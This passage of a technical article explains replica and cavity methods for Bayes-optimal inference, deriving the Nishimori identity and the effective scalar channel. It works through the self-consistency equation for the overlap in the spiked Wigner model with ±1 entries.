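# The replica-symmetric and cavity approach to Bayes-optimal inference: effective fields, fixed points and the decoupling of posterior marginals

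## Inferring many unknowns at once with the correct model

Statistical inference means working out unknown quantities from indirect and noisy data. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is the probability distribution of the unknowns before any data arrive, and a likelihood or noise model, which describes how the data depend on the unknowns. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns given the data. If the prior and the noise model are the ones that generated the data, the inference is Bayes-optimal, or matched, and no estimator does better on average than the one computed from the posterior.

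A computer can tabulate the posterior when there are only a few unknowns. But $N$ unknowns that each equal $+1$ or $-1$ have $2^N$ combinations, and even the probability that a single unknown equals $+1$ is a sum over half of them. Physicists studying disordered magnets in the 1970s and 1980s faced similar sums and developed the replica and cavity methods to handle them when $N$ is very large. When the inference uses the correct model, both methods show that, in a wide range of problems, each unknown behaves as if it had been measured separately through Gaussian noise. The strength of that noise solves a self-consistency equation.

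### The posterior as a Gibbs measure

Collect the unknowns into a vector $x=(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ and the data into $Y$. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, set the problem up as a game between a teacher and a student. Draw a hidden vector $x^*$ from the prior, with independent components of law $P_X$; this vector is the teacher. Generate $Y$ from it through the likelihood $P(Y\mid x^*)$. Then hand over $Y$, $P_X$ and the form of the likelihood, and keep $x^*$ back. A student is a vector drawn at random from the posterior,

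$$P(x\mid Y)=\frac{1}{Z(Y)}\,e^{-\beta H(x;Y)}\prod_{i=1}^N P_X(x_i),\qquad H(x;Y)=-\ln P(Y\mid x),\qquad \beta=1.$$

At $\beta=1$ this is Bayes' rule with the likelihood moved into an exponent. This form makes the posterior a Gibbs measure, the distribution that statistical physics assigns to a system in thermal equilibrium. $H$ is the energy (the Hamiltonian), $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, and the data act as frozen disorder, random but fixed while $x$ fluctuates. Any other value of $\beta$ corresponds to a student who assumes the wrong noise level. As $\beta\to\infty$ the measure concentrates on the vectors that fit the data best.

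The normalising constant $Z(Y)$ matters more than its humble role suggests. Its logarithm per unknown, averaged over data, is the free entropy,

$$F_N=\frac1N\,\mathbb E\ln Z(Y).$$

Physicists more often work with the free energy, which at $\beta=1$ is $-F_N$. When $Z$ is the full probability of the data, $-F_N$ is the Shannon entropy of the data per unknown, and subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves the mutual information between $x^*$ and $Y$. Dropping factors of $Z$ that do not depend on $x$, as is common, shifts $F_N$ by a known constant. For the noisy matrix introduced below, Barbier (2019), in *Mean-field theory of high-dimensional Bayesian inference*, bounds the variance of $\frac1N\ln Z$ by a constant over $N$, so one large dataset has practically the same free entropy as the average over datasets.

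Classical statistics keeps $N$ fixed and lets the number of observations $M$ grow, so the posterior shrinks to a point. Here both grow while their ratio $\alpha=M/N$ stays fixed, so the amount of evidence per unknown is constant and uncertainty can remain however large the system gets. For this regime, Zdeborová and Krzakala ask whether the data contain enough information to recover the unknowns and whether an efficient algorithm can extract it. The answers often change abruptly when $\alpha$ crosses a threshold at which the limiting free entropy is non-analytic, as at a phase transition in a material.

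### Two running models

Suppose that $N$ people belong to two camps, with $x^*_i=\pm1$ for the camp of person $i$, each value equally likely. For every pair there is one noisy measurement of whether the two are in the same camp:

$$Y_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{N}}\;x^*_i x^*_j+Z_{ij},\qquad i<j,$$

where the $Z_{ij}$ are independent standard Gaussians. This is the noisy matrix model, which the literature also calls the spiked Wigner model or, for $\pm1$ entries, $\mathbb Z_2$ synchronization. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the signal. With $N=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=2$, the signal in one entry is about $0.014$ against noise of size 1, so a single entry is nearly worthless. But there are $N(N-1)/2$ entries, each with a signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda/N$, and spreading the total over $N$ unknowns gives about $\lambda/2$ apiece. That count, from Barbier's lecture notes, explains the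 factor $1/\sqrt N$: any other scaling would make the task trivial or hopeless in the limit. It also shows why $\lambda$ takes over the part of $\alpha$ in this model, where $M$ grows like $N^2$.

Since $(x_ix_j)^2=1$, the quadratic term in the Gaussian likelihood is constant and the posterior reduces to

$$P(x\mid Y)=\frac{1}{Z(Y)}\,\frac{1}{2^N}\exp\Big\{\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}x_ix_j\Big\},\qquad J_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{N}}\,Y_{ij}=\frac{\lambda}{N}x^*_ix^*_j+\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{N}}\,Z_{ij}.$$

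That is an Ising model, the standard model of a magnet made of two-valued spins, with a random coupling between every pair. The noise term alone is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the most studied model of a disordered magnet or spin glass, at inverse temperature $\sqrt\lambda$. The other term pulls the spins towards $x^*$. When $\lambda<1$, this pull is too weak for any estimator to stay correlated with the teacher as $N$ grows, but when $\lambda>1$ even the leading eigenvector of $Y$ does. Li (2026) restates this threshold in *Efficient Posterior Sampling for $\mathbb Z_2$ Synchronization* and gives an algorithm that, for every fixed $\lambda>1$, draws students (samples from the posterior) in polynomial time, with a total-variation error that vanishes as $N$ grows. (Li's $\lambda$ is $\sqrt\lambda$ in our notation, so the threshold is 1 in both.)

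The second model is the generalised linear model. Here the unknowns are weights, and each observation depends on a weighted sum of all of them:

$$y_\mu\sim P_{\rm out}(\,\cdot\mid z_\mu),\qquad z_\mu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N\Phi_{\mu i}\,x^*_i,\qquad \mu=1,\dots,M.$$

The matrix $\Phi$ is known. Its entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, and in a learning problem its rows are the inputs and the $y_\mu$ are the labels. The factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps $z_\mu$ of order one, with variance close to $\rho$, the second moment of the prior, $\rho=\mathbb E[(x^*_i)^2]$. As with the matrix, one weight makes only a small difference to one observation, and it takes a number of observations proportional to $N$ to learn anything. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, write the posterior as

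$$P(x\mid y,\Phi)=\frac{1}{Z(y,\Phi)}\prod_{i=1}^N P_X(x_i)\prod_{\mu=1}^M P_{\rm out}\Big(y_\mu\,\Big|\,\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i\Phi_{\mu i}x_i\Big).$$

Different choices of $P_{\rm out}$ give different familiar problems. In linear regression, $y_\mu$ is $z_\mu$ plus Gaussian noise, and the energy is the sum of squared residuals divided by twice the noise variance. In the sign perceptron, a one-layer classifier, $y_\mu=\mathrm{sign}(z_\mu)$ without noise, so the likelihood of a weight vector is 1 if it classifies all $M$ examples correctly and 0 otherwise. For weights $\pm1$, $Z$ is therefore the fraction of the $2^N$ weight vectors that agree with every label, and a student is one of these vectors picked at random. The teacher always agrees with every label, so $F_N$ cannot drop below $-\ln 2$. The closer $F_N$ is to this bound, the further learning has progressed.

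In an older variant of the perceptron problem, the labels are coin flips rather than the outputs of a teacher, and the goal is to find how many random examples $N$ weights can fit (the capacity). This problem also involves a Gibbs measure, but that measure is not the posterior of any process that generated the labels, so the identity below does not apply to it.

### Replicas, overlaps and the Nishimori identity

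Take one dataset and draw several students $x^1,x^2,\dots$ from its posterior, independently of one another. These are the replicas. To compare two of them, or a replica and the teacher, one uses the overlap, the normalised inner product

$$Q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x^a_i x^b_i,\qquad Q_{*a}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x^*_i x^a_i.$$

For $\pm1$ unknowns, an overlap of 1 means the two vectors are identical, and an overlap of 0 means they agree at half the positions, as two independent coin-flip sequences do on average. $\langle\cdot\rangle$ denotes the average over replicas at fixed data, and $\mathbb E$ denotes the average over the teacher, the noise and, where there is one, the matrix $\Phi$.

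The overlap $Q_{12}$ is in principle measurable by anyone who can sample the posterior. The overlap $Q_{*1}$, which is the one that matters, requires the hidden vector. In matched inference the two have the same statistics, because of the Nishimori identity: for any bounded function $g$ of the data and $k$ vectors,

$$\mathbb E\big\langle g(Y,x^1,x^2,\dots,x^k)\big\rangle=\mathbb E\big\langle g(Y,x^*,x^2,\dots,x^k)\big\rangle .$$

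The proof writes out the left side, applies Bayes' rule to the first replica, and renames a variable:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E\langle g(Y,x^1,x^2,\dots)\rangle&=\int dY\,P(Y)\int dx^1\,P(x^1\mid Y)\;\big\langle g(Y,x^1,x^2,\dots)\big\rangle_{x^2,\dots}\\
&=\int dx^1\,P(x^1)\int dY\,P(Y\mid x^1)\;\big\langle g(Y,x^1,x^2,\dots)\big\rangle_{x^2,\dots}\\
&=\mathbb E\langle g(Y,x^*,x^2,\dots)\rangle .
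\end{aligned}$$

The last step holds because the teacher was drawn from the prior and its data from the likelihood. *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model* (2018) presents the same argument for the noisy matrix as a sampling experiment in which we draw $x^*$, then $Y$, then $n+1$ vectors from the posterior. Replacing the last of these vectors with $x^*$ leaves the joint law unchanged. We can replace only one replica at a time with the teacher, since there is only one teacher. The proof does not require $N$ to be large, the noise to be Gaussian or the unknowns to be independent under the prior.

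The identity requires the student's prior and likelihood to be correct. The middle line replaces $P(Y)\,P(x^1\mid Y)$ by $P(x^1)\,P(Y\mid x^1)$. If the student used some other posterior $\tilde P(x\mid Y)$, the product $P(Y)\,\tilde P(x^1\mid Y)$ would not be the joint law of teacher and data, and the identity and its consequences would no longer hold.

Choosing $g=Q_{12}$ gives the consequence that the rest of the theory leans on:

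$$\mathbb E\langle Q_{12}\rangle=\mathbb E\langle Q_{*1}\rangle\equiv q .$$

The average overlap between two students equals the average overlap between a student and the teacher. Applying the same argument to powers of $Q_{12}$ shows that the two overlaps also have the same distribution. A single number $q$ describes both overlaps here, whereas in a general disordered system one would have to track them separately.

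A case with one unknown shows the identity at work. Let $x^*=\pm1$ with equal probability and let $y=\sqrt r\,x^*+z$, with $z$ a standard Gaussian. The posterior mean is $\tanh(\sqrt r\,y)$. The student–student overlap is the average of its square and the teacher–student overlap is the average of its product with $x^*$, and by symmetry one may set $x^*=1$ in both. The identity then asserts that

$$\mathbb E\tanh^2(r+\sqrt r\,z)=\mathbb E\tanh(r+\sqrt r\,z),$$

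which is far from obvious as a statement about integrals. At $r=1$ both sides equal $0.550$. Now let the student be overconfident and take $\beta\to\infty$, so that the sample is always the sign of $y$. Two students then agree every time, with overlap 1, while their average overlap with the teacher is only $0.683$. A gap of this sort is the signature of a mismatched model.

The identities are named after Nishimori, who derived them around 1980 for spin glasses using a change of variables called a gauge transformation. In the noisy matrix one can flip the sign of every spin for which $x^*_i=-1$ and flip the couplings to match, which turns the teacher into the all-ones vector and leaves independent Gaussian couplings with mean $\lambda/N$ and variance $\lambda/N$. The Nishimori line is the line in the plane of these two parameters where the mean equals the variance, at $\beta=1$. On that line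 the magnetisation, the average spin, equals the overlap with the teacher, and *Vertical and reentrant ferromagnetic boundaries below the Nishimori point* (2026) still uses this equality to obtain the magnetisation of the magnet from the estimation problem. The physical meaning of the line was obscure until Iba, in *The Nishimori line and Bayesian Statistics*, showed that it is the condition for the assumed model to be the true one, and that the identity holds even without gauge symmetry. Barbier objects that calling the general version "Nishimori" is an abuse, since it is a simple consequence of Bayes' formula. The name remains in use, and recent work on learning, such as *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025), states the identity in the general form given here.

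### From the overlap to the error

The posterior marginal of unknown $i$ is its distribution once one has summed or integrated over all the others,

$$P(x_i\mid Y)=\int P(x\mid Y)\prod_{j\neq i}dx_j .$$

Marginals are enough for most practical purposes. The estimate of $x^*_i$ with the smallest expected squared error is the marginal mean $\langle x_i\rangle$, since the derivative of $\langle(a-x_i)^2\rangle$ with respect to $a$ vanishes at $a=\langle x_i\rangle$. For $\pm1$ entries, choosing the more probable value under each marginal maximises the expected number of correct entries. The most probable vector is the right choice only if any error counts as complete failure, and Zdeborová and Krzakala warn that it generically overfits when $M$ is comparable to $N$.

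The error of the posterior mean, per unknown, now follows by expanding a square:

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb E\|x^*-\langle x\rangle\|^2=\rho-2\,\mathbb E\langle Q_{*1}\rangle+\mathbb E\langle Q_{12}\rangle=\rho-2q+q=\rho-q .$$

The third term appears because $\|\langle x\rangle\|^2=\langle x^1\cdot x^2\rangle$ for two independent replicas, and the Nishimori identity makes it half the second in magnitude. So $q$ runs from $0$, for a prior of mean zero and useless data, up to $\rho$, for perfect recovery. A student used directly as an estimate has error $2\rho-2q$, by the same expansion without the averaging, which is twice the minimum. In the one-unknown example, the posterior mean has error $0.450$, a posterior sample $0.899$ and the sign of $y$ about $0.635$.

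For the noisy matrix this formula needs care. The data contain only products $x^*_ix^*_j$, so $x$ and $-x$ have equal posterior probability, every posterior mean is zero, and literally speaking $q=0$ at every $\lambda$. The error of 1 that results is correct and beside the point, since what one wants is the division into camps. One way out is to score the products instead, as Barbier (2019) does in *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference*:

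$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\big(x^*_ix^*_j-\langle x_ix_j\rangle\big)^2=\rho^2-\mathbb E\langle Q_{12}^2\rangle+O(1/N).$$

The other way is to break the tie with a little side information. Li shows that for $\lambda>1$, revealing a number of the $N$ entries proportional to $\log N$ is enough to make the overlap settle near one positive value. From here on, $q$ denotes that value for this model, and the error on the products becomes $\rho^2-q^2$. In generalised linear models the problem arises only when the prior is symmetric and the output ignores the sign of $z_\mu$, as when one observes $|z_\mu|$, so it does not affect linear regression or the sign perceptron.

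The squared overlap is also the link back to the free entropy. Differentiating $F_N$ for the noisy matrix, with a Gaussian integration by parts to remove the $Z_{ij}$ and the Nishimori identity to merge what remains, gives

$$\frac{dF_N}{d\lambda}=\frac14\Big(1+\mathbb E\langle Q_{12}^2\rangle\Big)+O(1/N).$$

The 1 in the bracket appears because the Ising form of the posterior leaves the constant quadratic term out of $Z$. With that term kept in the exponent, as in Barbier's lecture notes, the slope is $\frac14\,\mathbb E\langle Q_{12}^2\rangle$ alone. The slope of the limiting free entropy as a function of $\lambda$ therefore gives the optimal error. The limiting free entropy is the extremal value of an explicit function of two numbers, $q$ and a conjugate parameter $r$. This reduction to two numbers depends on the overlap concentrating on a single value, which physicists call replica symmetry.

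### Origins

The methods come from spin glasses. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick introduced their magnet, in which Gaussian random couplings join all pairs of spins, in *Solvable model of a spin-glass* (1975), the same year as Edwards and Anderson's theory of spin glasses; *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025) reviews the work that grew out of the two papers. At low temperature the overlaps of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model do not concentrate, and Parisi needed a more elaborate scheme, replica symmetry breaking, to solve it. Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro (1986), in *SK model*, recovered the full solution without replicas, using what became the cavity method, and Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, credits the same three with the book that summed up the physicists' theory. Gardner applied the replica method to neural networks by treating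 the weights as the fluctuating variables; *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) restates her result that $N$ weights of fixed total length can store $2N$ random patterns. With Derrida she also introduced the teacher–student perceptron, and replica calculations for $\pm1$ weights predicted a sudden jump to perfect learning once $\alpha$ passes about $1.249$. Tanaka (2002) brought the approach to communications engineering in *A Statistical-Mechanics Approach to Large-System Analysis of CDMA Multiuser Detectors*, computing the bit-error rate of a receiver that must separate many users transmitting at once over the same channel. This problem is linear regression with $\pm1$ unknowns, and Tanaka, in *CDMA multiuser detection, neural networks, and statistical mechanics*, draws the parallel with a perceptron learning from examples. Guo and Verdú, in *Randomly Spread CDMA*, extended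 the replica analysis to arbitrary inputs. None of these replica calculations was a proof, but Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for generalised linear models in 2017.

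## Removing one unknown: the cavity field and its self-consistency equation

The cavity method finds $q$ for the noisy matrix by comparing a system of $N$ unknowns with the system left after deleting one of them. *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model* notes that this deletion resembles leave-one-out methods in statistics. The method is named for the cavity the deletion leaves. When $N$ is large, the two systems have practically the same overlap. The deleted unknown, once put back, must therefore be as well aligned with the teacher as the others are on average, which gives an equation for $q$.

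### Splitting the log-posterior

Keep the prior $P_X$ general for now, with second moment $\rho$. Written out with the quadratic term of the Gaussian likelihood, the log-posterior of the noisy matrix is

$$\ln P(x\mid Y)=\sum_{j<k}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda}{N}}\,Y_{jk}x_jx_k-\frac{\lambda}{2N}x_j^2x_k^2\Big]+\sum_j\ln P_X(x_j)+\text{const}.$$

Pick one unknown $x_i$ and collect the terms that contain it:

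$$\ln P_X(x_i)+x_i\,h_i-\frac{\lambda}{2N}\,x_i^2\sum_{j\neq i}x_j^2,\qquad h_i=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{N}}\sum_{j\neq i}Y_{ij}x_j .$$

The term linear in $x_i$ has the form of a magnetic field acting on a spin, and $h_i$ is the field that the other unknowns exert on $x_i$. The quadratic term is simpler than it looks. By the Nishimori identity, $\frac1N\sum_jx_j^2$ has the same distribution for a student as for the teacher, and for the teacher the law of large numbers sends it to $\rho$. The term therefore becomes $-\lambda\rho\,x_i^2/2$. (For $\pm1$ entries it is a constant.)

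The terms without $x_i$ are themselves the log-posterior of a smaller problem with $N-1$ unknowns and a data matrix that lacks row and column $i$. Write $\langle\cdot\rangle_{\setminus i}$ for the average over this cavity posterior. Summing the full posterior over every unknown except $x_i$ gives

$$P(x_i\mid Y)\;\propto\;P_X(x_i)\,e^{-\lambda\rho x_i^2/2}\,\big\langle e^{x_ih_i}\big\rangle_{\setminus i}.$$

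The other $N-1$ unknowns now act only through the cavity field, a single random number given by $h_i$ with $x$ drawn from the cavity posterior.

### Why the cavity field is Gaussian

Substituting the definition of $Y_{ij}$ separates the signal from the noise:

$$h_i=\lambda\,x_i^*\,\frac1N\sum_{j\neq i}x_j^*x_j+\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{N}}\sum_{j\neq i}Z_{ij}x_j .$$

The cavity posterior depends only on the entries $Y_{jk}$ with $j$ and $k$ both different from $i$, so the noise $Z_{ij}$ in the deleted row is independent of everything drawn from it. Draw replicas $x^1,x^2,\dots$ from the cavity posterior, hold them fixed, and let only the deleted row of noise vary. Each replica has its own field $h_i^a$, and each field is a weighted sum of the same independent Gaussians. The fields are therefore jointly Gaussian, with

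$$\text{mean of }h_i^a=\lambda\,x_i^*\,Q_{*a},\qquad \text{covariance of }h_i^a\text{ and }h_i^b=\lambda\,Q_{ab}.$$

This is exact at every $N$, apart from the missing $i$-th term in the overlaps. With non-Gaussian noise of the same variance, the central limit theorem gives the same result for large $N$. Mordecki, Rahman and Sáenz (2026), in *A contiguity approach to replica symmetric marginals*, base a proof for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model on the same covariance.

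The large-$N$ assumption enters when the overlaps settle on fixed values. Suppose that $Q_{*a}$ and $Q_{ab}$ for $a\neq b$ both concentrate on $q$, while $Q_{aa}$ concentrates on $\rho$. Then the fields have variance $\lambda\rho$ and any two of them have covariance $\lambda q$, which means that

$$h_i^a=\lambda q\,x_i^*+\sqrt{\lambda q}\;z+\sqrt{\lambda(\rho-q)}\;\xi^a ,$$

where $z,\xi^1,\xi^2,\dots$ are independent standard Gaussians. The variable $z$ is common to all replicas, so the data determine it; it varies from one dataset to another, and from one unknown to another within a dataset. Each $\xi^a$ belongs to a single replica and describes how the field fluctuates under the posterior when the data are fixed. So for given data the cavity field has posterior mean

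$$\bar h_i=\lambda q\,x_i^*+\sqrt{\lambda q}\;z$$

and posterior variance $\lambda(\rho-q)$. With no information ($q=0$) all the randomness is posterior uncertainty, and with perfect recovery ($q=\rho$) none of it is.

### The marginal and the closed equation

For a Gaussian field, $\langle e^{xh}\rangle_{\setminus i}=\exp\{x\bar h_i+\tfrac12x^2\lambda(\rho-q)\}$. Put this into the formula for the marginal. The fluctuations contribute $+\tfrac12\lambda(\rho-q)x^2$, the likelihood had already contributed $-\tfrac12\lambda\rho x^2$, and $\rho$ cancels:

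$$P(x_i=x\mid Y)\;\propto\;P_X(x)\,\exp\Big\{\big(r\,x_i^*+\sqrt r\,z\big)x-\frac{r}{2}x^2\Big\},\qquad r=\lambda q .$$

This is exactly the posterior of $x_i^*$ for someone who knows the prior and observes only $y=\sqrt r\,x_i^*+z$. This one-variable problem is the effective scalar channel, and $r$ is its signal-to-noise ratio. The cancellation is needed because, with any other coefficient in front of $x^2$, the marginal would not be the matched posterior of a Gaussian measurement. For $\pm1$ entries, where the quadratic term is constant, Montanari and Sen (2022) arrive at the same channel in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, writing it as a direct measurement of $x_i^*$ with noise of standard deviation $1/\sqrt r$.

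The value of $q$ is still missing. By definition it is the average of $x_i^*\langle x_i\rangle$ over all unknowns, and every unknown has a marginal of the form just derived. Writing $\langle x\rangle_r$ for the posterior mean in the scalar channel,

$$q=\mathbb E\big[x^*\langle x\rangle_r\big],\qquad r=\lambda q ,$$

where the expectation runs over $x^*\sim P_X$ and $z$. The right side is a function of one number, so this is one equation in one unknown. When the prior is symmetric, assume that a vanishingly weak hint has settled the global sign.

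For a Gaussian prior of variance 1 the equation solves by hand. The posterior mean is $\sqrt r\,y/(1+r)$, the right side is $r/(1+r)$, and $q=\lambda q/(1+\lambda q)$ gives $q=1-1/\lambda$ when $\lambda>1$ and $q=0$ otherwise. For $\pm1$ entries the marginal is proportional to $e^{\bar h_ix}$, so the posterior mean is $\tanh\bar h_i$ and

$$q=\mathbb E\tanh\big(\lambda q+\sqrt{\lambda q}\,z\big).$$

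*TAP free energy, spin glasses, and variational inference* (2018) has $\tanh^2$ in place of $\tanh$, and the two forms agree by the one-variable case of the Nishimori identity.

### Working the numbers for $\pm1$ entries

Write the right side as $F(\lambda q)$ with $F(u)=\mathbb E\tanh^2(u+\sqrt u\,z)$. The value $q=0$ always solves the equation. To see whether there is another solution close to it, expand $\tanh^2h=h^2-\tfrac23h^4+\dots$ and use $\mathbb E h^2=u+u^2$ and $\mathbb E h^4=3u^2+O(u^3)$:

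$$F(u)=u-u^2+O(u^3).$$

The equation becomes $q=\lambda q-\lambda^2q^2$ to this order, and its non-zero solution is

$$q\approx\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda^2},$$

which is positive only for $\lambda>1$. This is the threshold quoted earlier, now derived. That nothing appears further from zero when $\lambda\le1$ follows from a property that Li records: $F$ is increasing and strictly concave, with slope 1 at the origin. The curve $F(\lambda q)$ therefore lies below the line $q$ for all positive $q$ if $\lambda\le1$, and crosses it exactly once if $\lambda>1$.

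The expansion is accurate only to first order in $\lambda-1$. At $\lambda=1.1$ it gives $0.083$, while the true solution is about $0.096$. Li also uses a lower bound that holds at every $\lambda>1$. The best linear estimate in the scalar channel has error $1/(1+u)$, and the posterior mean does strictly better, so $1-F(u)<1/(1+u)$. Setting $u=\lambda q$ gives $q>1-1/\lambda$. This bound is the solution for a Gaussian prior, so the amount by which $q$ exceeds it measures the gain from knowing that the entries are $\pm1$.

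Now take $\lambda=2$ and iterate $q\mapsto F(2q)$ from $q=1$. The first step needs $\mathbb E\tanh(2+\sqrt2\,z)$. A crude sum over $z=-2,-1,0,1,2$, weighted by the Gaussian density at those points, is already close:

$$0.399\times0.964+0.242\times(0.998+0.527)+0.054\times(1.000-0.680)\approx0.771 .$$

A finer grid gives $0.769$. The next iterates are $0.688$, $0.653$, $0.636$ and $0.627$, each roughly halving the distance to the limit $q\approx0.618$. Because $F$ is concave, any positive starting point leads to the same limit.

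The more probable value of $x_i$ under its marginal is the sign of $\bar h_i$. Given the teacher, $\bar h_i$ is Gaussian with mean $r\,x_i^*$ and variance $r$, so it has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt r)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. At $\lambda=2$, $r\approx1.24$ and about 13% of the signs are wrong.

| $\lambda$ | $q$ | lower bound $1-1/\lambda$ | noise of the equivalent direct measurement, $1/\sqrt{r}$ | wrong signs |
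|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 3.1 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 6% |

In the two-camp example with $N=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=2$, the whole data matrix gives as much information about one person's camp as a single reading of that person's label ($\pm1$) with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $0.90$.

### The cavity field and the full local field

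The central limit theorem cannot be applied directly to $h_i=\sum_jJ_{ij}x_j$ in the full posterior, without first deleting $x_i$. As Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) explain in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, the terms of the sum are correlated because every $x_j$ interacts with $x_i$. When $x_i=+1$, each $x_j$ is slightly biased towards the sign of $J_{ij}$, which raises the average of every product $J_{ij}x_j$ slightly.

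Each such shift is tiny, but they all have the same sign. Fixing $x_i$ moves the mean of $x_j$ by about $J_{ij}x_i$ times the posterior variance of $x_j$. The shift returns to $x_i$ multiplied by $J_{ij}$ once more, and the total is

$$\sum_jJ_{ij}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)\,x_i\approx N\cdot\frac{\lambda}{N}\cdot(\rho-q)\,x_i=\lambda(\rho-q)\,x_i ,$$

which does not vanish as $N$ grows. The cavity calculation gives the same quantity exactly. In the full posterior the joint density of the unknown and its field is

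$$P(x_i,h_i\mid Y)\;\propto\;P_X(x_i)\,e^{x_ih_i-\lambda\rho x_i^2/2}\,\exp\Big\{-\frac{(h_i-\bar h_i)^2}{2\lambda(\rho-q)}\Big\}.$$

Completing the square shows that, given $x_i$, the field is Gaussian around $\bar h_i+\lambda(\rho-q)x_i$. Averaged over $x_i$ it is a mixture of shifted Gaussians, one for each value $x_i$ can take, and in general not a Gaussian. Its mean is

$$\langle h_i\rangle=\bar h_i+\lambda(\rho-q)\,\langle x_i\rangle .$$

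The full local field is the cavity field plus the unknown's own back-reaction, which physicists call the Onsager reaction term. To get the cavity field from quantities in the full system, one must subtract this term.

Using the full local field in place of the cavity field makes an entry's sign look more certain than it is. At $\lambda=2$, an entry whose average cavity field is $1.24$ has posterior mean $\tanh1.24\approx0.84$, so its sign is negative with probability about 8%. Its full local field is $1.24+0.76\times0.84\approx1.88$, and the hyperbolic tangent of that is $0.95$, which would put the probability at about 2%. Using the full field counts the entry's own influence on the other unknowns as new evidence about the entry.

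### Where the derivation assumed something

The split of the log-posterior, the Gaussian law of the fields given the replicas, and the value $\rho$ of the self-overlap needed only a matched model. The derivation made two assumptions.

The larger assumption is overlap concentration, which we used to replace the random overlaps $Q_{*a}$ and $Q_{ab}$ with the single number $q$. Montanari and Sen derive the same equations by starting from independence. They replace the joint cavity posterior of the other unknowns with the product of its marginals. For $\pm1$ entries, each neighbour $j$ then contributes a separate field $\mathrm{artanh}[\tanh J_{ij}\tanh h_{j\to i}]$, where $h_{j\to i}$ parametrises the marginal of $x_j$ once $x_i$ is removed. Because $J_{ij}$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$, this field equals $J_{ij}\tanh h_{j\to i}$ up to an error that vanishes in the sum over $j$. They then assume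 that the averages $\frac1N\sum_jx_j^*\tanh h_{j\to i}$ and $\frac1N\sum_j\tanh^2h_{j\to i}$ concentrate.

Independence and overlap concentration are closely related. Let $C_{jk}$ be the covariance of $x_j$ and $x_k$ under the cavity posterior. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}C_{jk}^2=\big\langle Q_{12}^2\big\rangle-2\big\langle Q_{12}Q_{13}\big\rangle+\big\langle Q_{12}Q_{34}\big\rangle ,$$

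and if the overlaps concentrate on one value the right side tends to zero. Conversely, the covariances matter for the field because its posterior variance contains the noise term $\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j\ne k}Z_{ij}Z_{ik}C_{jk}$, which is negligible only when the average of $C_{jk}^2$ is small. Advani and colleagues make the same point in physical language. Dropping the off-diagonal terms is safe if the posterior has a single valley, a connected region holding nearly all the probability, and unsafe if it has several, since moving between valleys changes many unknowns together.

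Deleting a variable from a graph without loops leaves its neighbours exactly independent, and Altieri and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *An Introduction to the Theory of Spin Glasses*, describe the cavity method as exact there. In the noisy matrix every pair interacts, so weak dependence has to be proved. For a version of the model that also measures each unknown directly, *Finite Size Corrections and Likelihood Ratio Fluctuations in the Spiked Wigner Model* (2017) starts from a proof that the overlap converges to $q$ and uses the cavity method to show that its mean squared deviation is of order $1/N$. Li proves a similar bound with only the logarithmic number of revealed entries mentioned earlier. For fixed $\lambda>1$, the overlap's mean squared deviation is then at most a constant over $N$, and the sum of all the $C_{jk}^2$ is on average at most a constant times $N$. Since there are $N^2$ pairs,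 typical covariances are of order $1/\sqrt N$ or smaller, and the couplings are also of order $1/\sqrt N$.

The smaller assumption is that deleting one unknown does not change $q$. The cavity system is a noisy matrix of size $N-1$ with signal strength $\lambda(N-1)/N$ instead of $\lambda$. Its overlap has the same limit if $q$ has a limit that varies continuously with $\lambda$, and Montanari and Sen list this as a separate assumption. For $\pm1$ entries, the solution is continuous in $\lambda$, including at $\lambda=1$. With other priors, $q$ can jump at a particular $\lambda$, and the argument does not apply there.

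### The same argument without a teacher

Remove the signal from the couplings, and the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model remains. Every step above goes through, with the term $\lambda q\,x_i^*$ missing from the field, and the result is

$$q=\mathbb E\tanh^2\big(\sqrt{\lambda q}\,z\big).$$

Here $q$ is only the overlap between two samples, since there is no teacher to compare them with. The expansion near zero is $q=\lambda q-2\lambda^2q^2$. A non-zero solution again appears at $\lambda=1$, but it grows half as fast as with a teacher. At $\lambda=2$ it is about $0.31$ instead of $0.62$.

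For $\lambda>1$ this equation gives the wrong answer. Advani and colleagues point out that its solution has negative entropy, which is impossible for a system of two-valued spins. The error comes from replacing the overlaps with one number, since they do not concentrate at low temperature. At high temperature the replacement is valid. Mordecki and colleagues prove that the marginal of one spin converges to the cavity prediction when the external field is non-zero and the inverse temperature is below $1/2$ (they write $1/4$, because their energy counts every pair twice). They derive this convergence from overlap concentration, which they treat as a separate input and which is the part of the proof that depends most on the model.

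The two equations are related more closely than by analogy. Suppose that, with the teacher present, one did not know that the overlap $b$ with the teacher equals the overlap $q$ between students. The cavity argument would then give a pair of equations, which for $\pm1$ entries read

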